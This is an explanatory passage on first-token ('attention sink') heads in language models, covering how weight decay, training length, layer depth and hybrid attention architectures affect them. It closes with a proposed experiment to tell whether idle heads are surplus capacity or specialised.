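The first and last models predicted text about equally well, but one had five times as many first-token heads as the other. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, 15% of heads were first-token heads. A strong penalty raised that share to 41% but raised the loss only from 3.72 to 3.80. You therefore can't tell how many heads a model needs by counting its first-token heads.

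Longer training tended to increase the share of first-token heads. At a learning rate of 0.0002, doubling the number of steps raised it from 11.2% to 16.8% while the loss fell from 3.78 to 3.68. With only 50 or 100 million tokens of training text, the share was below 1%. If first-token heads were spare capacity, models with so little to learn might have had more of them. However, these models overfitted and may have used the extra capacity to memorise their training text.

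Depth is also a poor guide to whether attention is redundant. First-token heads are generally less common in the earliest layers, but this doesn't show that attention in deeper layers is redundant. In many models the early layers have to mark the first token before later heads can locate it, so the pattern would be rare in early layers regardless of how much the heads there contributed to the output. Sok and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because they removed whole layers, including the feedforward networks.

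Models that use ordinary attention in only some layers offer a better comparison. Only four of Jamba-v0.1's 32 layers contain attention heads. The others use Mamba, a method that carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Even so, 88% of Jamba's attention heads are first-token heads, which is evidence against the idea that such heads result from having too many attention layers. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Large models can evidently replace attention in most layers with another way of moving information between tokens, but this doesn't mean that they could leave it out without a replacement.

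### Unused heads and unnecessary heads

Surplus capacity and specialisation can look the same on any one text, because a head that is idle there may be essential elsewhere. One Llama 2 head, for example, matters for code but not for Wikipedia. The gates in Qiu and colleagues' models are usually nearly closed but open at some tokens, which would also fit a model made up largely of specialised heads.

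To tell whether idle heads are surplus or specialised, researchers would need to train models with different numbers of heads, keeping the head size and the feedforward network the same, and measure each head's output on many kinds of text. If the idle heads were surplus, the smaller models would match the larger ones on every kind of text, and the heads they lacked would correspond to heads that were always idle in the larger models. If the idle heads were specialised, the smaller models would do worse on particular tasks, such as code or recalling facts from a long document, even if their average perplexity hardly changed.
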